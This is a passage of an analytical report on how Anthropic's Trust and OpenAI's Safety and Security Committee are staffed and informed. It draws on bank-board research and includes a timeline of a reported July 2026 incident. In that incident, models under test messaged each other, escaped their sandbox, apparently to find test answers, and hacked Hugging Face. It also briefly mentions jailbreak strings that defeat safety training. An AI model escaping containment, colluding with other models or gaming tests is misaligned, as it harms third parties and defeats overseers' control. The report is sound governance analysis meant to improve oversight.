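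The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008 and dismissed their boards, as National Mortgage News' *New GSE Chairmen Appointed* reported. Shareholders had always elected most of the directors, and President George W. Bush had stopped filling the government's seats in 2004, so no presidential appointees were left when the companies collapsed. Their collapse therefore does not prove that government-appointed directors fail. The 2008 law that ended government appointments at the Home Loan Banks also ended them at both companies.

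The empty seats are a warning that a president who dislikes an oversight arrangement can undermine it without abolishing it, by declining to appoint anyone.

### What each method would mean for the Trust and the SSC

| Who appoints | Best argument for it | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | They know the work and will be frank with people they trust | They choose people who won't challenge them | The New York Stock Exchange under Grasso |
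| Shareholders | They can replace overseers who damage the company | They pay for caution, while others suffer most of the harm from recklessness | Most directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| The overseers | Nobody with money at stake controls the seats | Nobody corrects a group that chooses badly | Anthropic's Trust |
| The industry's members | They understand the business | They are the ones under supervision | The Federal Home Loan Banks since 2008 |
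| The government | It answers to voters | Political rewards, empty seats and unclear duties | Comsat |

Minow's phrase about a self-perpetuating loop could also describe the Trust, but the loop at the stock exchange was worse because it included Grasso, whom the directors were supposed to oversee. The trustees must consult Anthropic's chief executive about appointments. If they came to appoint only people he liked, the Trust would have the same defect without any change to its rules. Anthropic could guard against this by publishing how often its managers objected to a candidate and how often the trustees appointed the candidate anyway.

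**Shareholders.** If Anthropic's shareholders elected the trustees, the founders, who control most of those votes, would choose them. The Trust would add very little to the power the founders already have. The SSC belongs to a charity with no shareholders, so OpenAI would have to let the company's investors choose its members. Those investors would be electing people who could delay the products they had funded.

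**The overseers themselves.** The Trust's trustees currently choose their own successors. The main strength of this method is that a rich investor can't buy an election, but it can also perpetuate a mistake. If three of the five trustees came to think their job was mainly to help the company succeed, they could fill every later vacancy with people who agreed. A search run by outsiders, or a rule that one trustee must come from a list drawn up by an independent scientific body, would make this less likely.

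The SSC would probably gain from choosing its own members. Most of the Foundation directors who now appoint them also sit on the company's board. The Home Loan Banks have a similar problem, because directors from member institutions hold a majority when the board nominates people to represent the public. The CFTC let public directors also sit on the parent company's board, so it did not consider such overlap disqualifying in itself. But the Foundation could let the SSC nominate its own members, or leave nominations to the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board.

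**The industry.** Other AI developers could elect some of the trustees or committee members, as member institutions do at the Home Loan Banks. These developers would understand the technology, but they would also have a reason to elect people who would slow down a competitor. A single committee covering every developer would remove that incentive, but the developers might then all prefer overseers who left them alone.

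**The government.** California's attorney general could appoint one member of the SSC. That member would know better than Comsat's directors whom to serve, because the mission-only rule already defines what SSC members should consider on safety and security. Politics is the larger worry, because governments buy from AI companies and an official who wanted a model for military or police work might appoint someone who would approve it quickly. One appointee among five or six members could do little harm alone and would at least see what the others saw.

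Government could also have a role without making the appointment. OpenAI could send the names of SSC candidates to the attorneys general for comment, as the Home Loan Banks do with their regulator. It could also have the SSC send the attorneys general a yearly report on what the committee had approved or delayed, like the one a regulatory oversight committee sends to the CFTC.

If an outsider has the right to fill a seat, the rules should cover what happens if the seat stays empty, as the government's seats at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. Letting the remaining overseers fill the seat themselves after 90 days would stop an appointer from weakening the body by doing nothing.

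## Choosing for independence or expertise, with evidence from banks since 2008

Whoever appoints members to an oversight body has to weigh independence, which means having no stake in the company and owing its managers nothing, against expertise in what the company does. It is hard to find both in one person because many of the people who understand frontier AI best learned about it at an AI company and may still own shares in one.

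Banks offer the best evidence on whether to choose directors for independence or expertise. Researchers can compare hundreds of banks, and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested them all at once. Bank failures also hurt people who never agreed to the risk, such as taxpayers, much as a dangerous AI model could. After the crisis, many reformers blamed weak boards and called for directors who were more independent or knew more about finance. Research since then only partly supports either demand.

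### Why a loyal director might choose more risk

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, funded by $95 billion of deposits and $5 billion of shareholders' money. Its managers can follow a safe plan that earns $1 billion for certain, or a risky plan with an 80% chance of earning $4 billion and a 20% chance of losing $15 billion. The risky plan is worse overall, because its average gain is only $0.2 billion. But shareholders can't lose more than the $5 billion they put in, so their average gain from the risky plan is $2.2 billion. Depositors, or the government that insures them, bear the rest of any loss.

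A director who serves the shareholders faithfully will prefer the risky plan. Managers may be more cautious, because their careers depend on this one bank, while its investors can spread their money over many companies. Independent directors are supposed to make managers serve shareholders, so directors who succeed at this could make the bank riskier.

### Independent boards and the crisis

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, compared the share returns of large banks around the world from July 2007 to December 2008. Their analysis of boards covered 98 banks and used a commercial rating of how well each board was set up to serve shareholders. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards generally did worse. Banks whose shares had risen most in 2006 also did worse, which suggests investors had rewarded risks that later went wrong. Banks with more capital and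 more deposits did better.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, found a similar pattern in a larger sample and tried to explain it. They studied 296 banks, insurers and brokerages in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets, and counted any director who was not a full-time employee as independent. They measured returns from January 2007 to September 2008, just before the largest government rescues. The average firm's shares lost 29% of their value. Among otherwise similar firms, those with ten percentage points more independent directors, equivalent to one more on a board of ten, had returns about four percentage points lower.

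If those outsiders had pushed managers to take more risk, their firms should have looked riskier before the crisis. Erkens and colleagues measured risk by the estimated chance that a firm would default within a year and by the volatility of its share price. Neither measure was significantly linked to board independence. Both were higher at firms where institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, held more of the shares, and those firms also lost more in the crisis.

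Fifty-seven of the 296 firms sold new shares during the crisis, and firms whose boards were more independent raised more money. Selling shares at a very low price is expensive for existing shareholders but makes bankruptcy less likely. When a firm filed for such a sale, its shares fell by about 2% relative to the market, and the cost of insuring its debt against default fell slightly. Among the firms that raised no money this way, the link between independence and poor returns was no longer statistically significant.

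The directors seem to have accepted a loss for shareholders that protected the firm's creditors, which is almost the opposite of taking risks with other people's money. There was also some evidence that the sales helped firms survive, because firms that raised more capital were less likely than comparable firms to disappear from the stock exchange.

Share returns during a crisis are therefore a poor way to judge an oversight body meant to protect the public. They measure what happened to shareholders, so a board that accepts financial losses for the sake of safety will look bad. An AI developer's share price might well fall on the day its board delayed a model, whether or not the delay was wise.

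Other studies suggest that independent directors made banks a little more cautious. *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) covers between 193 and 322 US financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, all with more than $1 billion in assets. Those with more independent boards had less volatile share prices, although the link was weaker among the larger institutions. Institutions with more independent boards were also more likely to receive money from the government's rescue programme. That could mean they were in worse trouble, or only that they took cheap money when the government offered it.

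Even the finding about returns is disputed. According to *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012), a study of about 300 US banks by Cornett and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards had better returns in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues used a strict definition of independence, which excluded lawyers and consultants who did other work for the bank. They found a negative link between independence and returns in all four versions of their analysis that estimated it, but the link was statistically significant in only two.

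Boards were not randomly assigned to these banks. Most of the studies recorded who sat on each board in 2006, so the crisis can't have caused the differences between boards. But a bank that was already planning to grow fast might have recruited respected outsiders to reassure investors. Its later losses would then be due more to its plans than to anything the outsiders did.

Taken together, the studies give fairly good evidence that some shareholders wanted more risk, and little evidence that independent directors gave it to them.

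### Directors who knew finance

The case against financial experts is stronger. Minton and colleagues counted independent directors as experts if they worked in finance, had a finance job at another kind of company, taught a subject such as economics or accounting, or invested professionally. About a quarter of independent directors met this definition, and more than a fifth of the institutions had no experts. JPMorgan Chase had two experts among its 12 independent directors when the crisis began.

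Institutions with more financial experts on their boards had more volatile share prices before the crisis, with better returns in 2006 and worse ones afterwards. Among large banks, those with more experts also held less capital to absorb losses. One standard deviation more expertise, a fairly typical difference between institutions, went with an extra loss of about five percentage points in 2007 and 2008, when the average loss was 40%. The link between expertise and losses disappeared in the full sample once Minton and colleagues controlled for property lending and some other features of the balance sheet, but it remained among the larger institutions. The published version, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), kept the main conclusion that more expertise went with more risk before the crisis and worse performance during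 it.

In a summary of their work, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011) suggested two possible reasons. Experts may have understood especially well that shareholders gain from risk, and acted on their duty to them. Or they may have been comfortable with complicated investments that would have worried other people. Minton and colleagues also considered reverse causation, in which a powerful chief executive first chose a risky strategy and then picked experts to approve it. They found no evidence of this, but couldn't rule out that risk-taking banks attracted experts in some other way.

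Shareholders of banks with more experts earned significantly worse returns over the whole period from 2003 to 2008, not just in the crisis. This doesn't rule out a shrewd plan to profit at the public's expense, since a reasonable gamble can still lose, but it fits overconfidence at least as well.

German cooperative banks help separate the two explanations, because their owners have less to gain from a gamble. Members generally have one vote each and get back only what they paid for their shares when they leave. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking*, studied 200 of these banks between 2004 and 2009. More financial expertise on the supervisory board was associated with more risk and no better performance. They suspected that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. If so, an expert overseer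 who doesn't stand to profit from shares might still take too much risk.

### Risk officers with standing

Expertise looks more useful when it belongs to someone whose job is to control risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together these companies held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the six parts of the score concern the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risk across the whole bank:

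- whether the bank has one
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the bank's five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's

The other two parts concern the board's risk committee, the directors who oversee the risks the bank takes. A bank scored higher if at least one independent member had experience in finance, and if the committee met more often than average.

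Ellul and Yerramilli compared these scores with tail risk, which they defined as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk during it. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would lower an average loss of 4.7% on the worst days to about 4.1%.

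This is a modest improvement, and the risk officers may not have caused all of it. A cautious bank might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid bad loans for other reasons. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself in different years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture, and still found the link. But a bank could also become more cautious in the same year that it strengthened its risk staff, and they acknowledged that the two effects were very difficult to separate.

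Banks didn't seem to learn much from their own mistakes. Those with the highest tail risk during Russia's financial crisis in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and did not improve it any faster. Investors gave them little reason to improve, since banks with strong risk management had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in ordinary years.

It may also matter whom the risk officer reports to. Aebi and colleagues studied 372 US banks from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 38%. Neither having a risk officer on the executive board nor having a risk committee made a significant difference to returns. But in a smaller group of 85 banks with more detailed records, banks did significantly better than the rest if their risk officer reported directly to the board of directors, and significantly worse if the officer reported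 to the chief executive.

Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have produced the result. The reasoning is still plausible, because a chief executive who wants growth has a reason to ignore a subordinate who recommends caution. In a boom, a bank with an effective risk officer may also earn less than its competitors, and somebody has to defend that to investors.

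OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendations to the chief executive. If the bank result holds for AI companies, the group should report to the Safety and Security Committee as well, and the committee should have a say before anyone dismisses the group's leader.

Written limits set by the board may also help. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies, found less tail risk and better performance at those whose boards had adopted "risk appetite" practices, which means deciding in advance how much risk the company should take. An AI developer's safety framework is similar if the board sets the limits and managers can't quietly change them.

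### Compulsory risk committees

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the crisis, required larger banks to have risk committees. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) gives the original thresholds as $10 billion in assets for a board risk committee and $50 billion for a chief risk officer as well. Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve requires both independence and expertise at banks of that size. An independent director must chair the committee, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The chief risk officer must report to both the committee and the chief executive.

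Most of the banks covered by the Act already had a risk committee, according to *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, 2021), so researchers could compare banks that chose to have one with banks that had no choice. In the full paper of the same title (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from 2003 to 2018, banks that set up a committee only because of the law did not become less risky. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower tail risk, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Among these banks, those with more risk expertise on the committee also had fewer bad assets and better risk-adjusted returns.

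The banks that set up committees voluntarily may already have cared more about risk, so their committees may not explain the whole result. The result for the other banks is more useful to a lawmaker, because it shows what happened when the law required a committee that the board had decided against. Many of those boards may have had good reason not to want one. At a simple bank that mostly makes loans, the ordinary accounts show directors how the loans are doing, and an audit committee already checks the accounts. A large bank that trades complicated products depends on specialised estimates of how much it could lose. No standard rulebook governs those estimates, so somebody on the board needs the time and knowledge to judge whether they are reliable.

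Frontier AI developers are much more like the complex bank. Their accounts don't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and there is no settled way to measure it. If a model fails a test of dangerous knowledge, an overseer needs to be able to ask whether the model lacks the knowledge or the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out.

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees, each for more than an hour. The chairs described questioning managers and working closely with senior risk staff. They also said that tasks required by regulators took up much of their time and left less for monitoring. This evidence needs some caution, because few people would describe their own committee as a rubber stamp and bankers often complain about regulation. But a committee that spends most of its meetings on required reviews could easily miss a risk those reviews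 don't cover.

An effective committee may not reduce risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) argued that a committee can be valuable to shareholders even if the bank remains as risky as before. A board that trusts its information may take more risk. A safety committee at an AI company could have the same effect if better tests gave directors the confidence to release models sooner. That might be fine if the tests were good, but the committee's effect would still depend on what its members are trying to achieve.

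### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it failed on 10 March 2023. Its parent company had more than $200 billion in assets, so it also needed a chief risk officer. The officer stepped down in April 2022, and the bank had no permanent replacement until around the end of the year. Interest rates rose steeply during those months, reducing the value of the long-term bonds in which the bank had invested much of its customers' money. In March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day.

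The bank bought most of its bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it still had a risk officer, so the later vacancy could better explain its slow reaction than the purchases themselves. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that the bank's own model had shown too much interest-rate risk, and that managers responded by changing the model's assumptions. A strong risk officer who reported to the board might have objected to that change.

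The committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. Those meetings would have raised the bank's score on Ellul and Yerramilli's measure, and its lack of a risk officer would have lowered it, which seems about right. Frequent meetings don't help much if nobody present can tell that the model's new assumptions are wrong.

Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which failed the same spring, also had risk committees. Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) reports a theory from the writer Richard Cassin that other directors probably defer to the risk committee. Stulz and colleagues also listed this as a drawback, because directors who are not on the committee may stop paying attention to risk. The three failures are weak support for the theory, because every listed American bank of that size had to have a risk committee, including those that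 survived.

Bank Director points out that JPMorgan Chase, a milder example, had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, when its London office lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy. These controls didn't prevent the loss, but the bank had enough capital to absorb it and remained profitable that year. An AI developer may have no comparable protection if a model causes irreversible harm.

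### Boeing's safety committee

In an example from outside finance, Boeing's board had no committee specifically responsible for aircraft safety when two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The board created a permanent safety committee in August 2019, chaired by Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to monitor safety, and in 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. As part of the settlement, Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The case gave other companies a legal reason to set up safety committees, whether or not the committees work, because a board that has one can show that it tried to monitor safety.

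In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Boeing's safety committee had by then existed for more than four years. In February, a group of experts reporting to the US aviation regulator described a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture.

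One accident doesn't prove that the committee was useless, because nobody knows how many others it may have prevented, and directors can't inspect bolts themselves. But Boeing had changed what its board paid attention to without fixing how its factory worked. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it appointed a distinguished safety committee but left its engineers working to the same deadlines.

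### Who sits on the Trust and the SSC

Anthropic's trustees and the members of OpenAI's SSC should have much less reason than bank directors to take risks for shareholders' benefit, because the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and SSC members are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests when they decide on safety. But these rules don't give members technical knowledge or prevent experts from being overconfident.

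The table shows the four trustees serving in October 2026 and the members of the SSC, assuming that its four earlier members all stayed.

| Member | Body | Career | Position in relation to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Trust | Global health | No financial stake |
| Richard Fontaine | Trust | National security policy | No financial stake |
| Ben Bernanke | Trust | Economics and central banking | No financial stake |
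| Christopher Stubbs | Trust | Physics | No financial stake |
| Zico Kolter | SSC | Machine learning research | Foundation board only |
| Paul Christiano | SSC | AI alignment research | Foundation board only |
| Paul Nakasone | SSC | Military cyber operations | Both boards |
| Adam D'Angelo | SSC | Software business | Both boards |
| Nicole Seligman | SSC | Law and media business | Both boards |

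The Trust leans towards independence. That suits its main job of choosing directors, which depends more on judgment than on technical skill. Bernanke also has rare experience of what happens when companies misjudge their own risks. Ellul and Yerramilli's paper opens with a remark he made as chair of the Federal Reserve, that senior managers at some firms had not fully understood how exposed they were to risky mortgages. But to notice the same failure at Anthropic, somebody has to understand the company's tests, or at least know whom to ask.

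The trustees could make up for this by choosing directors with the knowledge they lack, but they have mostly chosen experienced executives. The two directors on Anthropic's safety and risk committee in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, did not come from AI research. Narasimhan is a doctor who ran drug development at Novartis before leading the company, so he has experience judging whether evidence of a product's safety is good enough, which is probably more relevant than experience selling software. It would still help if the committee had a member who could look at a test of an AI model and explain what was wrong with it.

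The SSC has more technical knowledge, which it needs to judge individual models. Its two specialists in AI research, Kolter and Christiano, are also the only members who do not sit on the company's board, so OpenAI did not have to trade independence for expertise in those two seats. But the other three members, who make up a majority of the committee, do sit on that board.

Bank research also suggests choosing experts carefully. General financial expertise was associated with more risk, while risk expertise on a voluntary committee was associated with fewer bad assets. These findings come from different studies with different definitions, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it makes sense. Someone who has spent ten years launching AI products knows a great deal about models but may have come to see every delay as a setback, and has different knowledge and habits from someone who has spent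 ten years looking for ways to make models misbehave. Kolter helped write a 2023 paper that showed how automatically generated strings of text could make chatbots ignore their safety training, which is a good qualification for a job that involves doubting a company's safeguards.

Safety researchers have blind spots too. Many of them have worked together, share assumptions about which dangers matter most, and have friends at the companies they would oversee. A committee made up only of safety researchers might watch closely for a model that resists control but overlook one that encourages lonely users to depend on it. Nakasone's knowledge of cyberattacks or Shah's knowledge of public health could help with risks that such a committee might miss.

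The other directors need to stay involved, whoever the specialists are. Anthropic's board could require its safety and risk committee to bring the most dangerous models to the full board for a vote, and to record any disagreement among the committee's members. Directors who had to vote on such a model would find it harder to assume that two colleagues had dealt with it.

The Trust's fifth seat, vacant in October 2026, would suit someone who has tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Christiano, one of the first trustees, had that sort of background. Many suitable candidates will have worked for an AI company or own shares in one. The Trust could ask them to sell the shares, and could adopt the futures exchanges' rule that a business tie from the past year disqualifies a candidate. The rule would exclude people who had just left a developer but allow those who had been out of the industry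 for longer.

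## Keeping the overseers informed and staffed

Even an expert trustee or committee member can't act on a danger that nobody has mentioned. Overseers usually learn about risks from the managers they oversee, who choose what to report and when. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but it will probably approve a model if the summary it receives leaves out a failed test. Information can fail to reach the people who need it without any dishonesty. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and the leaders who had dealt with an earlier warning did not know what some of their staff had already seen.

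### Four ways to learn of a danger

Suppose engineers notice that a model under test has reached the internet, which it should not have been able to do. They fix the gap and carry on. The company's safety committee could find out about the incident in four ways.

If a problem arises between scheduled briefings, managers might mention it at the next one, perhaps three weeks later. Briefings keep members of the oversight body up to date on things managers already consider important, such as test results for a forthcoming model. They leave out anything managers haven't heard about or believe they have fixed.

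The committee may also have a right to request information. Members can use it to follow up a vague answer or get the data behind a summary, but they have to know what to ask. If a member asks whether any model has escaped its test environment, the answer will be useful only if the person giving it knows about any escapes.

If the committee had its own staff, they could read the incident log every morning. They would be the most likely to spot a small recurring problem, because they would have time to compare this week's log with last month's. But they would see only what they could access through the company's systems, and two analysts would struggle to keep up with a large engineering team.

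Finally, an engineer who thinks her manager dismissed the problem too quickly could go straight to the committee, and so could an outside tester. This channel can work even when managers are hiding something. It fails if nobody recognises the danger, or if those who do are afraid of losing their jobs or contracts. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, took OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers as a sign that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their incidents. Whatever the reasons, employees who have seen colleagues dismissed may hesitate to report a problem.

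### What Anthropic tells the Trust

The trustees can ask Anthropic for information under a separate agreement, and the charter entitles them to advance notice of a few major actions. They receive most of their regular information under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version in force since July requires Anthropic to brief them regularly on model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and its analysis of the risks. Anthropic (2026) made these briefings a formal requirement in April, two and a half years after it announced the Trust. The framework doesn't define "regularly" or require a briefing before each launch.

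Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a risk report, which covers what its models can do, how it limits the dangers, and whether the benefits justify the risk that remains. The report goes through four stages:

1. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft.

2. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and outsiders usually comment too.

3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

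4. They send the report, their decision and the colleagues' comments to the board and the Trust.

The trustees therefore usually hear about a decision after managers have made it. The comments are valuable because they can show the trustees where staff disagreed with the final version. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could notice if a manager left out something important.

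In one situation, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This applies when Anthropic's argument that a risky model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The February version of the framework already included this rule, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

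This is the closest the trustees come to a direct veto, but the framework doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role", and the managers who approve the report have some control over how much it relies on that argument. The board can also change the framework after consulting the trustees, without their consent. This power is therefore much less secure than the Trust's right to elect directors.

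Since April the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for the reviewers it chooses. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people carrying out the review may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Outside reviews could partly make up for the trustees' lack of AI specialists. A review is compulsory only if a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI calls a very high bar, and the public version of the report omits important information. The trustees can decide that a report omits important information.

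Outside reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments may arrive five weeks after the trustees first see the report. By then, a model that managers had approved could already be on sale. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews finished before the trustees begin theirs, and may require this later.

Anthropic staff who suspect a breach of the framework can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, and prompt notice of any that Anthropic has substantiated and that involve a material safety risk. The framework doesn't mention the Trust in this process. The directors the Trust elected would see the updates and could presumably alert the trustees, but it would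 be simpler to let staff report to a trustee as well.

### What OpenAI tells the SSC, and who helps it

OpenAI briefs the SSC on its tests of major models, and the committee can ask for more. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority, according to Not For Private Gain. Managers have a good reason to answer the committee's requests quickly when a launch is waiting, but less reason during training or internal testing, when the committee's silence doesn't delay anything.

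The committee's biggest weakness is probably its lack of staff. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members are all part-time, and if five of them each gave it one day a week, they would together work about as many hours as one full-time employee. The two main reports on the July incident alone came to about 130 pages.

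The SSC may have help that outsiders can't see. The conditions OpenAI agreed to with California and Delaware require the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the agreement setting out this support isn't public. Some of the company's employees may work full-time for the committee. If so, it matters who sets their pay and who can dismiss them, because an analyst who expects to return to a product team may be reluctant to delay that team's model.

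Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe the Foundation's whole role. The description is still odd, because a committee of the Foundation can halt the company's releases.

A committee without its own analysts also depends on how the company organises the analysts it employs. As Constantin explained, OpenAI disputes the report that it disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. If those assessments did become less thorough, the SSC might have no independent way to tell.

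Pay affects how much time members can give. A small fee might be enough for someone who reads four summaries a year, but someone who questions test results every week needs to be paid properly for that time. A flat cash fee is safer than shares. Anthropic's framework doesn't set the trustees' hours or pay or give them their own analysts, though they can ask the company for resources.

### The July 2026 incident

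In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet and, in most cases, prevent them from communicating with one another. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models got out, largely to look for answers to the test, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

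The first three columns of the table follow two accounts that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, the summary *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The last column is a judgment about when a safety committee should have been told.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | Should a committee have heard? |
|---|---|---|---|
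| 12 May | Models in training began leaving messages for one another | Apparently nobody | Not yet |
| About 26 May | Models reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this and some of the messages | Yes, in a short notice |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to the test and the messages, and advised that the test need not stop | Yes, that day |
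| 5 July | After a crash, responders found that an internal system had been compromised | The security team and the leaders in charge of incident response | Yes, before testing resumed |
| 7 July | Testing resumed | Whoever approved the restart, whom OpenAI did not name | Yes, with a chance to object |
| 11–13 July | Models broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | Nobody could have told it |
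| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer | Staff knew of the attack but not its source | Perhaps |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the cause | The security team, then executives | Yes, at once |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Everyone | It should already have known |

Two groups of employees noticed the models' messages before 5 July, one in late May and the other while handling the alert on 27 June. According to OpenAI, the leaders who responded to the July crash were not aware of the messages or their significance. If those leaders had briefed the SSC honestly on 6 July, they would probably have described a break-in to one internal system and said the security team had already dealt with it.

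A right to ask questions would have helped only if a committee member had happened to ask one of those two groups. Analysts with access to the alerts would have had a better chance of connecting the events. A rule requiring OpenAI to tell the SSC within a day whenever a model got round its restrictions might have been even more reliable. The committee would then have heard in late May, about six weeks before the attack, again at the end of June, and once more before testing resumed.

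Part-time members might not have done better with this information. OpenAI's security staff knew more than the committee would have, and let the test continue in June. But somebody who had received three similar notices in six weeks might at least have asked for a longer pause. The models got back onto the internet the day after testing resumed.

OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), credited its own security team with discovering the activity. In Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI had noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been told. Both accounts can be true, because an internal alert did start OpenAI's investigation, but on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

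### What is still unknown

The most important unknown is whether anyone told the SSC about the warnings in May, June or early July. OpenAI didn't answer this in its August accounts, and Not For Private Gain still didn't know in September. It is also unclear who approved the restart on 7 July and whether that person had heard about the alert ten days earlier.

The SSC was involved soon after the discovery. In its July announcement, which it updated several times, OpenAI wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their effects. On 24 July a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI has given few details of this oversight.

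The outside investigation can't fill the gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded every warning before the restart, so the public account of what employees knew in May and June comes only from OpenAI. If the SSC had commissioned the investigation, it could have asked for one that covered events from May onward. The SSC may have agreed to the shorter period, but nobody has explained the choice.

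OpenAI's two August accounts differ slightly on how serious the missed warnings were. In the summary, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report, published the same day, uses "could have".

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted its largest run on 28 August, Not For Private Gain reported. OpenAI also began requiring automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in many more training runs and tests. It estimated that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

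For the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a clear improvement on the practice on 27 June, when on-call staff could let a test continue without having to rule out a serious problem.

OpenAI is also writing a protocol for models that behave in ways it did not intend. As OpenAI described it, the protocol covers which events staff must escalate, how they do so, which teams respond, and who can pause work or approve a restart. None of these parts, as described, requires anyone to tell the SSC. The committee had a role in reviewing OpenAI's remedies after the incident, but that doesn't ensure it will learn of the next one sooner.

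Another case suggests that late reporting may be a wider problem. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review reporting, the Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to report a hack into the country's national health-care system. It would be useful to know when in that period the SSC found out.

Anthropic's framework has a similar gap, since it provides for regular briefings but sets no deadline for telling the trustees about an incident. Axios reported that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

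### Signs that overseers are well informed

Outsiders can check how many people work for an oversight body and who can dismiss them, even though they can't attend its briefings. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI for details of the SSC's access to the company's technology and for specific figures on the committee's funding and staff, so that the public could track those figures over time. Even three analysts would help if only the committee could dismiss them and they could read incident reports without asking managers first.

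A written deadline for reporting incidents is another good sign, but its usefulness depends on when it starts. If a 24-hour deadline had started when any employee noticed a model getting round its restrictions, the SSC would have heard about OpenAI's problem in May. The committee might have heard nothing until 20 July if the deadline had started when managers recognised a serious incident.

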